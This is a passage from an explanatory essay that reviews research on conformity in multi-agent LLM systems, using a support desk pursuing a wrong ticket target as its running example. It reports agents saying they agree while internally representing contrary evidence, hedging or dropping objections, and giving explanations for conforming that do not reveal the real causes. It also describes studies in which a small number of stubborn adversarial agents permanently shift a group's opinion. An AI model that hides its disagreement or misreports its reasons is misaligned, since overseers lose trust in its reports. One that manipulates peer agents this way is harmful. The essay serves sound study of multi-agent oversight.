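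Half of the desks should have a right goal but misleading complaints, like those about merged duplicates. Otherwise a group that objected to every goal would get a perfect score. The researchers would then record how often the agents in each design questioned a wrong goal, how often they questioned a right one, and how many tickets they had closed by then.

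## Whether an agent that disagrees says so

An agent can conclude that its goal is wrong and never tell anyone. If the fifth support agent decides from the complaints that the ticket target is a mistake, the others can't act on this until it objects, and it has to keep objecting until the group decides. It might drop the objection when the other four disagree, or put it so mildly that they don't notice. Reid and colleagues list conformity among the main ways groups of agents fail, because agents that reinforce each other's errors create a false consensus.

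An agent is sometimes right to yield to the others. If they have contacted a hundred customers and found that ninety have working software, the fifth agent should take this seriously. Psychologists call it informational influence when someone follows others because they seem to know more, and normative influence when someone follows others to avoid conflict or win acceptance. The two look the same from outside, but when an agent yields to fit in, the group loses that agent's evidence without any benefit.

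### Yielding to information and yielding to fit in

Most experiments on conformity in language models use questions with right answers. A model may then agree with the majority because the majority's view is evidence about the answer, or because of social pressure. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) criticises earlier designs for failing to separate these two influences. It adds that asking a model why it conformed doesn't establish which one was responsible, because the explanation may only repeat phrases from the model's training data.

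In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a meeting of 20 should display a banana or an apple in the room, a question with no right answer. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit, told it that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other, and asked it to vote. Four of the six models switched more often when everyone could see their vote than when the ballot was anonymous. Anonymity doesn't change what the colleagues know, so the researchers treat the difference as normative conformity.

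GPT-5.1 barely reacted to losing its anonymity, but it switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in a later performance evaluation. Informational influence also had an effect, as five of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the prompt said that the colleagues had seen the room's walls and lighting. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly conformed under any condition.

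The choice of fruit is trivial, and a model given forty angry messages might keep disagreeing for longer. Still, the result on evaluation raises a concern about centralised designs. An orchestrator checks its workers' results, so a worker could easily infer that disagreement will count against it.

### Giving up a right answer

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a test called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answered each question alone, and then again after six other agents whose answers the researchers had scripted. There were four versions of the group:

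- Correct guidance: the others give the right answer.
- Wrong guidance: the others all give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the others are right in several earlier rounds and then wrong.
- Doubt: the others are wrong in several earlier rounds and then right.

The table shows how often the group changed the outcome for five of the eleven models. The first column of figures covers questions the model got wrong alone, and the other three cover questions it got right alone.

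| Model | Errors fixed, correct guidance | Right answers lost, wrong guidance | Right answers lost, trust | Right answers lost, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all of these conformity rates, but the last column measures something closer to the opposite. In the doubt version, a model abandons the right answer even though all the others now give it, apparently because the others were wrong before.

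An independent agent can also reject good advice. Llama3.1-70B ignored the other agents almost regardless of whether they were right, so it would hold to its own objection but rarely accept one from another agent. Qwen2-7B would make a poor objector because it followed the others almost whether or not they were right. Qwen2-72B was better at telling good advice from bad, although the comparison is rough because the two columns cover different questions.

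Conformity grew with the number of earlier rounds the agents had shared. In the trust version, Llama3-70B lost 33.9 per cent of its right answers after one earlier round and 44.4 per cent after five. This is a reason for a support agent to raise its doubts early, before the agents have agreed on a long run of tickets.

The researchers also asked two models to explain 514 of the answers in which they had conformed to the group. Llama3-70B admitted the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. These explanations may not reveal the real causes, but they suggest that a company can't rely on interviewing its agents afterwards to find the objections they dropped.

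The models in BenchForm date from 2024 or earlier. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested twelve open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks. Each model saw seven scripted peers agree on a wrong answer, and the researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time on average. For the six models that solved at least 70 per cent of the questions unaided, the figure was 10.4 per cent.

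In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people went along with the group on about 32 per cent of trials when everyone else in the room misjudged the length of a line. The models conformed less often, but each one conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. Whether a company has chosen the right target is a hard question with no answer key, so the 10.4 per cent figure probably understates how often an agent would abandon a correct doubt about its goal.

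Asch also found that a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity to about 5.5 per cent. An ally made no significant difference to the models' conformity on average (13.3 against 14.1 per cent). Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with one ally and almost never with four. Most smaller models stopped giving the wrong answer only as its supporters lost their majority.

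### Who the others are

Soffer and colleagues then labelled the peers by group. A majority from the model's own group raised conformity to 16.7 per cent, and a majority from another group lowered it to 7.6 per cent. Even with arbitrary labels, a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2 per cent of the time.

Labels also affected how models responded to an ally. When all seven peers were AI systems, a model followed their wrong answer 17.4 per cent of the time. When one of the seven was a human who gave the right answer, the rate rose to 20.0 per cent. A manager who joined the support agents' discussion as one voice among many might therefore strengthen the view he or she opposed.

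This complicates the idea of adding a different language model to the support desk to vary the group's opinions. A model facing a wrong majority labelled as another developer's gave in only 6.9 per cent of the time, so the newcomer would be more likely to stick to its objection. But the others would be less likely to accept it. Models followed a wrong majority from their own family 16.4 per cent of the time when they had no ally, and 21.6 per cent of the time when an ally from another family gave the right answer.

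Reasoning before answering removed most of these effects. It halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, and left almost no penalty for an objector from another family (8.4 against 8.1 per cent). The scripted peers also gave only the letter of their answer, whereas an agent that quotes the complaints gives the others something to consider besides its label.

### Agreeing in public

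*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to a disagreement about goals. Groups of 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a rule that all employees must return to the office. Sixteen of the 20 had prompts stating that they privately opposed the policy, and they confirmed this when asked in private before the discussion. Across eight models and 100 policies, between 64 and 94 per cent of these opponents conformed in public.

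These figures say little about what agents do spontaneously, because the prompts pushed the opponents towards silence. They told each opponent to "fit in", and they described signs that most of the group supported the policy, which was false. YS removed both instructions in a further test:

| Model | Conformity, full prompt | Conformity, neither instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 53.3% |
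| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 52.4% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7% | 91.6% |

YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction itself. That goes too far, because the shorter prompt still included who had endorsed the policy, and the scenarios were meant to make dissent socially risky. One was set in a staff meeting with the personnel department present. A model playing a worried employee there may keep quiet because a worried employee would.

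The scoring program searched each statement for words such as "concerns" or "reasonable", and it also counted a statement with neither kind of word as conforming. Human readers who checked 100 of the GPT-4o-mini discussions found more conformity than the program did (70.1 against 57.8 per cent), so the program doesn't seem to have exaggerated it overall. For goal correction, a neutral remark still counts as a failure to object. Few groups changed their public position after one agent spoke up, though GPT-4o groups did so in almost half the scenarios.

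The main experiment may be more informative about deployed agents than its artificial prompts suggest. A company that tells its support agents to be agreeable colleagues, and to remember that everyone is committed to the ticket target, has unintentionally written nearly the same prompt.

### What an agent still represents after it yields

An agent that gives in to its peers may have changed its mind, or it may only be saying that it agrees. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the model to tell which had happened. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. To answer "Madrid", a model has to identify Spain, which is never mentioned in the text. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome".

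As the agent began its second answer, the researchers examined the model with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in its intermediate layers into the words the model is disposed to produce. Their score measures how much more often the unstated step ("Spain" in this example) appears among the top 100 words than an unrelated name does. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 is the maximum.

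They ran the test with the agent's first answer visible in the conversation and again with it hidden. The scores below are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Score, answer visible | Score, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
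| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When agents could see their first answer, those in three of the four models gave the peers' answer while still representing their own unstated step to some degree. Only 14 of these agents had given in on a question about a capital, so the result comes mainly from other kinds of question, such as which country a person was born in. Llama agents barely represented the step until the researchers hid their earlier answer. In an exploratory test, the researchers strengthened the representation of the original step in agents that had given in. This restored the original answer in up to 41 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they strengthened an unrelated name. Strengthening the original step had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

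Ni and Zou caution that a model may represent the step without believing the answer it leads to, because it may be working through the question again. A score near zero also doesn't show that an agent was persuaded. In a control test, a coordinator ordered every agent to state a set answer whatever it believed, and the score fell to 0.04 or less in three models, even though nobody had tried to persuade the agents. The questions also came from only the 3 to 9 per cent of facts that each model knew well enough to use.

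Even so, the findings are a reason not to read much into unanimity. If all five support agents say the ticket target is fine, some may still be registering the evidence against it internally. Reading their internal activity might help a company find such agents, but it would not replace a vote. When copies of each model debated freely, the answer most agents stated after one round of discussion was at least as accurate as the one most represented internally.

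### Deferring to a superior

In a centralised support desk, the workers don't see each other's messages, so a majority can't put pressure on them, but the coordinator can. In the control test by Ni and Zou, agents obeyed the coordinator about 100 per cent of the time, while between 8 and 90 per cent gave in to three peers. These results aren't directly comparable, because the coordinator demanded a particular statement and the peers only gave their own answers.

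*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolated the effect of a superior's power more carefully. Teams of five agents used product data and customer reviews to write business reports on 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a hierarchical team, whose manager could send work back for revision up to twice, and one from a flat team, whose manager could only comment. The teams otherwise had the same roles and tools, and each role used the same language model in both.

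The flat teams' reports scored slightly higher for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and for clarity. The hierarchical teams' reports contained 53 per cent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", although they were not longer. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were about as good as the flat teams' reports, and each revision was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in clarity. Workers complied even though refusing would have had no consequences for them.

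Agachan and colleagues used language models to judge the quality of reports, and did not measure whether workers spoke up. But readers can easily miss a hedged objection. "Some customers may be experiencing issues" is much easier to ignore than "we are closing tickets without solving them". Argyris's managers did something similar when they "rounded out" their reports.

An agent can have this kind of influence without real power. *Belief in Authority* (2026) reports that agents with authoritative roles kept to their positions in discussion while ordinary agents gave way, and that the role label produced this effect even when the researchers controlled what the agents said. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that handled medical cases in sequence. The third agent gave a biased recommendation, and in some runs the prompts for the next two agents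 drew attention to its experience while noting that authorities can be wrong. Changing only the wording of these prompts could switch the group between making no errors and being wrong every time.

YS found no consistent link between authority and conformity. Conformity stayed between 80 and 88 per cent whether a chief executive had ordered the policy or a few people had casually mentioned it. The agents already conformed so often that a stronger authority had little room to raise the rate.

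A subordinate agent's objection has an effect only if the orchestrator acts on it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examined 16 systems in which an orchestrator received advice from several subordinates. When one subordinate gave a risky response and another contradicted it, the orchestrator acted on the risky response in 72 per cent of cases on average, and at least 48 per cent in every system.

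An agent that doubts the goal may be more willing to disagree with the majority as other agents leave it, since some models conform less to a smaller majority. An orchestrator's authority, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many agents agree with it, and a worker that can't message the other workers may never learn that they share its doubts. A hybrid design with direct links between workers could help them find this out, but it would also expose each worker to the opinion of the rest.

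### Ways to protect an objection

The most direct protection is to ask each agent for its view before it sees any other agent's. Soffer and colleagues recommend that agents commit to answers separately and that the system combine these answers before any discussion starts. They didn't test this, but Ni and Zou's comparison gives it some support. Three of their four models gave in less often when they could see their own earlier answer, and for Qwen3.5-4B the drop was large. The fourth, Llama, gave in more often, so a company would have to test the method on the model it uses.

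Bito and colleagues found four models to be more independent when anonymous, so secret ballots should reduce the pressure to fit in. An agent's claim to have held a secret ballot is less effective. In the experiment by YS, one agent told the others that an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent of them opposed to the policy, and opposition then came into the open in 25 per cent of GPT-4o groups and 36 per cent of Llama groups. Saying only that several people had privately shared the same concerns worked better, at 64 per cent for GPT-4o and 47 per cent for Llama. Kimi groups responded to neither. A real ballot run by the surrounding software might be more persuasive, because the agents would not have to trust one agent's report.

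Anonymity also removes a reason to listen. The fifth support agent's objection to the ticket target deserves attention because that agent reads the complaints, but an anonymous vote hides this from the others. The desk could attach the evidence to the vote and leave off the agent's name, but the others could probably guess who cast it because only one agent reads the complaints inbox.

Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Weng and colleagues tried telling models to be independent thinkers and, separately, asking them to double-check their answers. To measure independence, they took the questions a model got right alone and calculated the share it also got right in both the trust and doubt versions.

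| Model | No remedy | Independent persona | Double-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 28.6% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.6% | 68.6% | little change |

In the trust version, double-checking raised the share of right answers that Qwen2-72B lost from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent. When it double-checked, the model tended to drop its own answer and side with the majority. Soffer and colleagues warn that longer reasoning can also make a model less willing to accept a majority that is right, and that companies often limit such reasoning to save money.

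A designer can also make objecting part of an agent's job. Huang and colleagues' Challenger instructions did this for errors in other agents' work. Every team in Agachan and colleagues' experiment had a critic, so the results don't show how much the critic helped. The critic checked claims against product data but had no instruction to question the report's purpose.

An agent assigned to question the ticket target follows its instructions by objecting, so its tendency to comply makes it more likely to dissent. But if it must always object, its objections give the group no information, because it would object to a good target just as readily. Its instructions should let it report that it found no problem, and should require it to quote the complaints when it does find one.

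## When a group of peers stays in a wrong position

Suppose the fifth support agent objects clearly and attaches the complaints, but the other four keep the ticket target. They may have read the complaints and found them weak, but each may also be keeping the target because it sees the other three doing so. In that case, the group can keep the target even after the reasons for it no longer apply, and might choose differently if it could start again.

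*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics from the physics of magnets to work out when a group's wrong position lasts. The agents in the experiment chose between opinions rather than goals. They had no central authority and no instruction to agree, so the experiment shows what conformity alone can do to a group of equals.

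### How agents respond to a majority

The main experiment used 50 copies of one language model, each holding one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The answer became that agent's new opinion. Agents gave no reasons, remembered nothing from earlier steps, and couldn't see their own previous opinion.

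A single number, the collective opinion *m*, describes the state of the group. If *N*ₐ agents hold opinion A and *N*ᵦ hold opinion B, out of *N* in total, then

*m* = (*N*ₐ − *N*ᵦ) / *N*.

The value of *m* is 1 when everyone holds A, −1 when everyone holds B, and 0 when the group is evenly split. If 45 of the 50 agents hold B, *m* is −0.8.

De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at each value of *m*. For almost all the models and opinions they tried, the results fitted the same S-shaped curve:

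*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so *P*(*m*) always lies between 0 and 1. The parameter *β* measures how strongly the majority influences agents. At zero, agents choose at random, and at high values even a modest majority makes their choice almost certain. The parameter *h* is the agents' own bias, which is positive if they lean towards A and works like a head start in votes. With *h* = 0.1, an agent facing a group that is 55 to 45 against A is equally likely to choose either opinion.

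### When a wrong majority lasts

Suppose the agents lean towards opinion A, meaning that they would settle on A if they started evenly split between A and B. This section calls a majority for B wrong because it goes against the agents' own leaning. B may still be right by the standard of the people they work for.

If *β* = 2, *h* = 0.1 and 90 per cent of the agents hold B, the next agent to answer will choose A with probability ½[tanh(−1.4) + 1], or about 6 per cent. That is less than the 10 per cent who hold A, so A's share falls as more agents answer. If *h* were 0.3 instead, the probability would be about 12 per cent, and A's share would rise.

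The group stops moving, on average, when the probability of choosing A equals the share of agents who already hold it, which is (1 + *m*)/2. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)].

With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, this equation has three solutions, at about −0.93, −0.20 and 0.97. The group can remain at the first, where a little over 96 per cent of the agents hold B, or at the last, where nearly 99 per cent hold A. The middle solution, where 60 per cent hold B, is the threshold between them. A group that starts with a smaller majority for B tends to recover, but a larger majority tends to grow towards near-unanimity.

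A stronger bias moves the dividing point closer to the wrong resting point, until they meet and both disappear. After that, a wrong majority of any size dissolves. To find the bias at which this happens, plot both sides of the equation against *m*. When the two points meet, the curve on the right just touches the straight line on the left, so its slope is 1. The slope is *β*(1 − *m*²), which means that *m* = −√(1 − 1/*β*). Putting this value back into the equation and solving for *h* gives the condition for a lasting wrong majority:

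|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*)) / *β*.

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh, and the rule uses the absolute value of *h* so that it applies to a bias in either direction. The condition also requires *β* to be greater than 1, because a weaker pull can't sustain a wrong majority.

For *β* = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A wrong majority therefore persists when *h* is 0.1 but dissolves when it is 0.3. The limit rises from 0.14 for *β* = 1.5 to 0.43 for *β* = 3, because agents that conform more need a stronger leaning of their own to leave the wrong position.

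### Nine models and 100 pairs of opinions

De Marzo and colleagues fitted the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political but with a few trivial ones such as cats versus dogs. More than 60 per cent of the pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. In those pairs a wrong majority would last if one formed, but the figures don't measure how often one forms.

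They then checked the condition directly by taking 20 random pairs for each model and running ten simulations that began with 95 per cent of the agents on the wrong side. The formula's limit correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed wrong from those on which they recovered.

Whether a group gets stuck in a position can depend on the question and the model. Gemma agents, for instance, settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 70 per cent started against it, runs ended on either side, and when 90 per cent did, almost every run stayed against it. The same agents returned to renewable energy from any starting point, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered on the gender question too.

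The percentages depend partly on the prompt's wording. All five versions produced an S-shaped curve, but *β* and *h* shifted enough that a pair could meet the condition under one version and fail it under another.

De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because the larger model in a family usually conformed more. But the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families they compared. Weng and colleagues found the opposite in their tests of Qwen2, where the larger model followed a wrong majority far less often than the smaller one. Those tests had right answers, whereas a choice between cats and dogs gives an agent nothing to reason about. The question of whether the ticket target is a good one probably falls between these cases, since it has no answer key but agents can weigh evidence about it.

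The agents also answered with little or no reasoning, because the researchers switched it off or set it to the minimum in the models that offer it. Reasoning halved conformity in the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, so agents that reason before answering might have a lower *β*. Nobody has measured this in De Marzo and colleagues' setting.

### Pushing a group over, and pushing it back

In another experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 of these stubborn agents pushed 50 ordinary ones to the other side, and the ordinary agents stayed there after the stubborn ones were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

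No agent remembered the episode. The group kept its position because each agent, on its turn, read a list of opinions that the stubborn agents had helped to produce. Removing the source of a bad idea or clearing each agent's history therefore may not remove the idea if the agents can still see one another's opinions.

According to the abstract, "small numbers of adversarial agents" can do this irreversibly. In the case the paper plots, however, the stubborn agents made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group. Fewer might have been enough, since a related experiment on the same question used no more than 30. According to the paper, fewer than 10 per cent is sometimes enough, but only for opinions that meet the condition by a wide margin.

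The same mathematics gives the number of stubborn agents a group can withstand. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, it takes about 28 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones to push the group from the right side to the wrong one, and about 11 to push it back. De Marzo and colleagues present this as a vulnerability, but honest objectors could correct a group in the same way. They would have to hold their position until the group moved, and could then stop, because conformity would keep the others in the new position.

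The number of objectors needed depends heavily on which way the ordinary agents lean. If they lean towards the wrong goal, the figures swap, and correcting the group takes 28 objectors instead of 11. A support agent whose instructions read "reduce the number of open tickets" presumably leans towards the ticket target. One unyielding agent among four others is equivalent to 25 per 100, which would be enough to correct the support desk's goal if the others leaned towards the right goal, but not if they leaned towards the ticket target. This is only a rough guide, since the formula is meant for large groups.

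### Small groups and the role of chance

In a small group, a few unlikely choices in a row can overturn a majority. If five agents followed the same curve, with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, a group unanimous for the wrong opinion would take about 160 decisions on average, or 32 per agent, to reach a majority for the right one. A group unanimous for the right opinion would take about 740 decisions to reach a wrong majority. These figures are an extrapolation, because De Marzo and colleagues checked the curve only for groups of 20 to 500. But they suggest that a small group might switch between goals where a large one would stay with the same goal. In the larger groups, conformity stayed as strong or grew slightly while the agents' own bias tended to weaken, so a lasting wrong majority is at least as likely.

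*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied group size with a different task. Two agents met at random and each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings but never saw the whole group. The researchers recorded how four language models responded to every possible memory, then used those records to simulate groups far larger than they could run directly.

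In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified the agents' initial preferences, turning a slight leaning into a near-certain outcome. It sometimes created a preference among agents that had begun neutral, and sometimes reversed an existing one. Llama agents, for example, individually preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", the four models had almost the same preferences individually, yet groups running two of the models settled on "her" and groups running the other two settled on "his".

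Luck in the first few meetings often decided which word a small group chose. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A company therefore couldn't ask each agent alone about the ticket target and predict from the answers what its support desk would settle on. It also couldn't safely test five agents and then deploy fifty. The bias *h* in De Marzo and colleagues' formula avoids the first problem because they measured it while agents could see a group's opinions. Interaction may distort support agents' preferences less than it did in Flint and colleagues' task, where the agents' only aim was to match another agent's word and neither word was better. Support agents have other reasons to choose a goal.

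### What does not carry over to goals

De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw a list of names and opinions. They couldn't give arguments or show each other evidence, so the experiment had no equivalent of the fifth support agent's forty complaints. A group that stays wrong under these conditions might change its position if one member could explain why it should.

The lack of memory could make the group either more or less likely to stay in a wrong position. A support agent that can see its own earlier answer might be less likely to give up a correct objection, as most of Ni and Zou's models were. But the four agents that support the ticket target would also see their earlier answers, and might be less likely to change them.

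Every agent ran on the same model and could see all the others. The experiment shows that a group of peers can get stuck in a wrong position. The researchers did not test a centralised design, so the experiment gives no reason to think that an orchestrator would do better.

### Whether fewer contacts would help

Letting each agent see only a few others, instead of everyone, may not keep a group from getting trapped in a wrong position. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of limited contact with the word-matching task in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Groups took up to 12 times as long to agree when each agent could meet only four fixed neighbours. But in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word usually won whatever the pattern of contacts.

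They also gave some agents a fixed commitment to the word the rest of the group had rejected. For most models, fewer of these agents were needed to overturn the agreement in sparse networks than in fully connected ones, although Llama groups sometimes showed the opposite. The number needed also depended heavily on the committed agents' position in the network. In the network where contacts were most unequally distributed, the typical share required was 3 per cent if the committed agents had the most contacts, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest.

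Passaro and colleagues treat this as a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but it could also help a group correct a wrong goal. Sparse contact would give the fifth support agent more time before the others agreed, and a well-connected position would give its objection more influence. This is an inference from a game about words, and the same conditions would equally help an agent that is mistaken about the complaints.

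Other experiments make sparse contact look less promising. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models revised their confidence in a claim after receiving a peer's message, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the populations' final confidence, which depended instead on each model's tendency to drift in one direction and on the wording of the messages. Populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims, and drift could cause this even when most agents did not start out wrong. This agrees with Passaro and colleagues' finding that the pattern of contacts rarely changed which word won.

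Connecting every agent to every other may even protect an objector. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) reports that the network's shape affected a minority's survival only when its opinion was inherently persuasive or "stubborn". In those cases, a fully connected network could help the minority survive, while a lattice, in which agents hear only from those nearby, could help to remove it.

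De Marzo and colleagues' figures can't simply be applied to a sparse network either. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents whether to share a social-media post after telling them how many of their contacts had shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had done so, it shared the post at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. To predict its own agents' behaviour, a company would have to measure *β* and *h* with the number of contacts each agent actually has.

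### Whether outside evidence would help

In De Marzo and colleagues' terms, good evidence would change the agents' bias. If the support agents had *β* = 2 and a bias of 0.1 towards the right goal, evidence that raised the bias above 0.27 would make even a unanimous wrong majority unstable. Each agent would become more likely to choose the right goal whatever the others did, so no new majority would have to form first. None of these experiments tested this, and we don't know whether forty complaints would move a real agent's bias that far.

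The evidence would also have to reach most of the agents. If only the fifth agent reads the complaints, only its bias changes, and it is again one stubborn agent among four others. Showing all five agents the complaints would probably help more than having the fifth agent say it finds them convincing, because its opinion only adds one more entry to the list.

Regular surveys of randomly chosen customers might help even more. Unlike the agents' opinions, survey results don't depend on what the group currently believes, and they keep supplying evidence after the first objection has failed. But bad evidence could also make the agents abandon a goal that the company should keep.

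### Whether an orchestrator would help

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares central and peer arrangements more directly. Groups of seven agents judged whether 448 claims from a fact-checking website were true. In the central arrangement, six agents reported to a hub, which decided once. In the peer arrangement, agents exchanged judgements with their neighbours for up to ten rounds. A formula combined the judgements, giving more weight to confident ones, and the researchers varied how much weight each agent gave its own judgement.

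| Seven GPT-4o agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hub, counting only the other agents' judgements | 69% |
| Hub, counting its own judgement three times as heavily as each of theirs | 82% |
| Hub, counting only its own judgement | 77% |
| Peers with two neighbours each, same three-to-one weighting | 79% |
| Peers all connected, same three-to-one weighting | 85% |

The hub did not clearly outperform the peers. Han and colleagues report standard errors of up to 9 percentage points, so small gaps in the table may mean little. The connected peers agreed faster and were more accurate on average, but more contact also produced more confident errors.

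The hub's ability largely limited the group's accuracy. With a GPT-3.5 hub, accuracy was 77 per cent even when half of the other agents ran on the stronger GPT-4o. That hub also agreed more often with agents that shared its model (81 per cent of the time) than with the GPT-4o agents (69 per cent), although the GPT-4o agents were right more often. An orchestrator at the support desk might similarly give less weight to an objection from an agent built on a different model.

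An orchestrator can break the loop that De Marzo and colleagues describe if it keeps the workers from seeing each other's opinions. This follows from the design, but no experiment here confirms that it frees a group from a wrong goal. The outcome also depends on how the orchestrator uses the workers' reports. If it only counts them, its decision will reflect any bias the workers share, and if it tells each worker that the other four support the ticket target, it restores the list of opinions that kept the peers stuck.

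## How a group decides whether to change its goal

A group that agrees through informal majority pressure hasn't followed a decision rule, but the support company could give its desk one. An agent would propose a change of goal in writing, certain agents would approve or reject it, and the rule would turn their verdicts into a decision. The rule might let the orchestrator decide alone, require two approvals, or call for a vote. Each of these rules will sometimes lead to missed corrections and sometimes to wrongful revisions, but the proportions will differ greatly from rule to rule.

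### Proposals as projects

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out these proportions for organisations that choose among investment projects in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). In their model, each project is either good or bad, and everyone who evaluates one makes mistakes and tells the others only whether they approve.

A proposed new goal can serve as the project. It is good if it would bring the desk closer to what the company wants, and bad otherwise. Good proposals are rarer than wrong goals, because an agent can be right that the ticket target is a mistake and still propose something worse.

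Let *p* now stand for the probability that one judge approves a proposal. If two judges must both approve, the desk adopts the proposal with probability *p*². If approval by either of two judges is enough, the desk rejects the proposal only when both reject it, so the probability of adoption is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or *p*(2 − *p*). If at least two of three judges must approve, the probability of adoption is the probability that all three approve, *p*³, plus the probability that exactly two do, 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which adds up to *p*²(3 − 2*p*).

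Suppose each judge approves 80 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual rates for changes of goal.

| Rule | Good proposals adopted | Bad proposals adopted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Both of two | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Either of two | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Two of three | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The single judge is halfway between the two-judge rules, because the average of *p*² and *p*(2 − *p*) is *p*. A second judge therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. With three judges and a majority vote, the desk makes fewer errors of both kinds than with one judge.

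### How the best rule depends on the proposals

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the desk should use the rule that leads to the fewest errors. The table shows the expected number of errors per 100 proposals.

| Rule | 20% of proposals good | 50% good | 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 28.0 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| Both of two | 14.4 | 22.5 | 33.3 |
| Either of two | 41.6 | 27.5 | 8.7 |
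| Two of three | 19.4 | 16.0 | 11.5 |

When most proposals are bad, the desk should demand both approvals, and when nearly all are good, it should accept either one.

Costs matter in the same way. Let *g* be the share of proposals that are good, *M* the cost of rejecting a good one and *W* the cost of adopting a bad one. The choice of rule then depends on a single ratio:

*κ* = (1 − *g*)*W* / (*gM*).

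With the judges above, "either of two" has the lowest expected loss of the four rules when *κ* is below about 0.22, "two of three" when *κ* is between 0.22 and 2.03, and "both of two" when *κ* is higher. If one proposal in five is good and the two errors are equally bad, *κ* is 4 and the desk should require both approvals. If missing a good change is four times as bad as adopting a bad one, *κ* falls to 1 and "two of three" is better. When *κ* is above about 7, the desk would do better to ignore every proposal than to use any of these rules.

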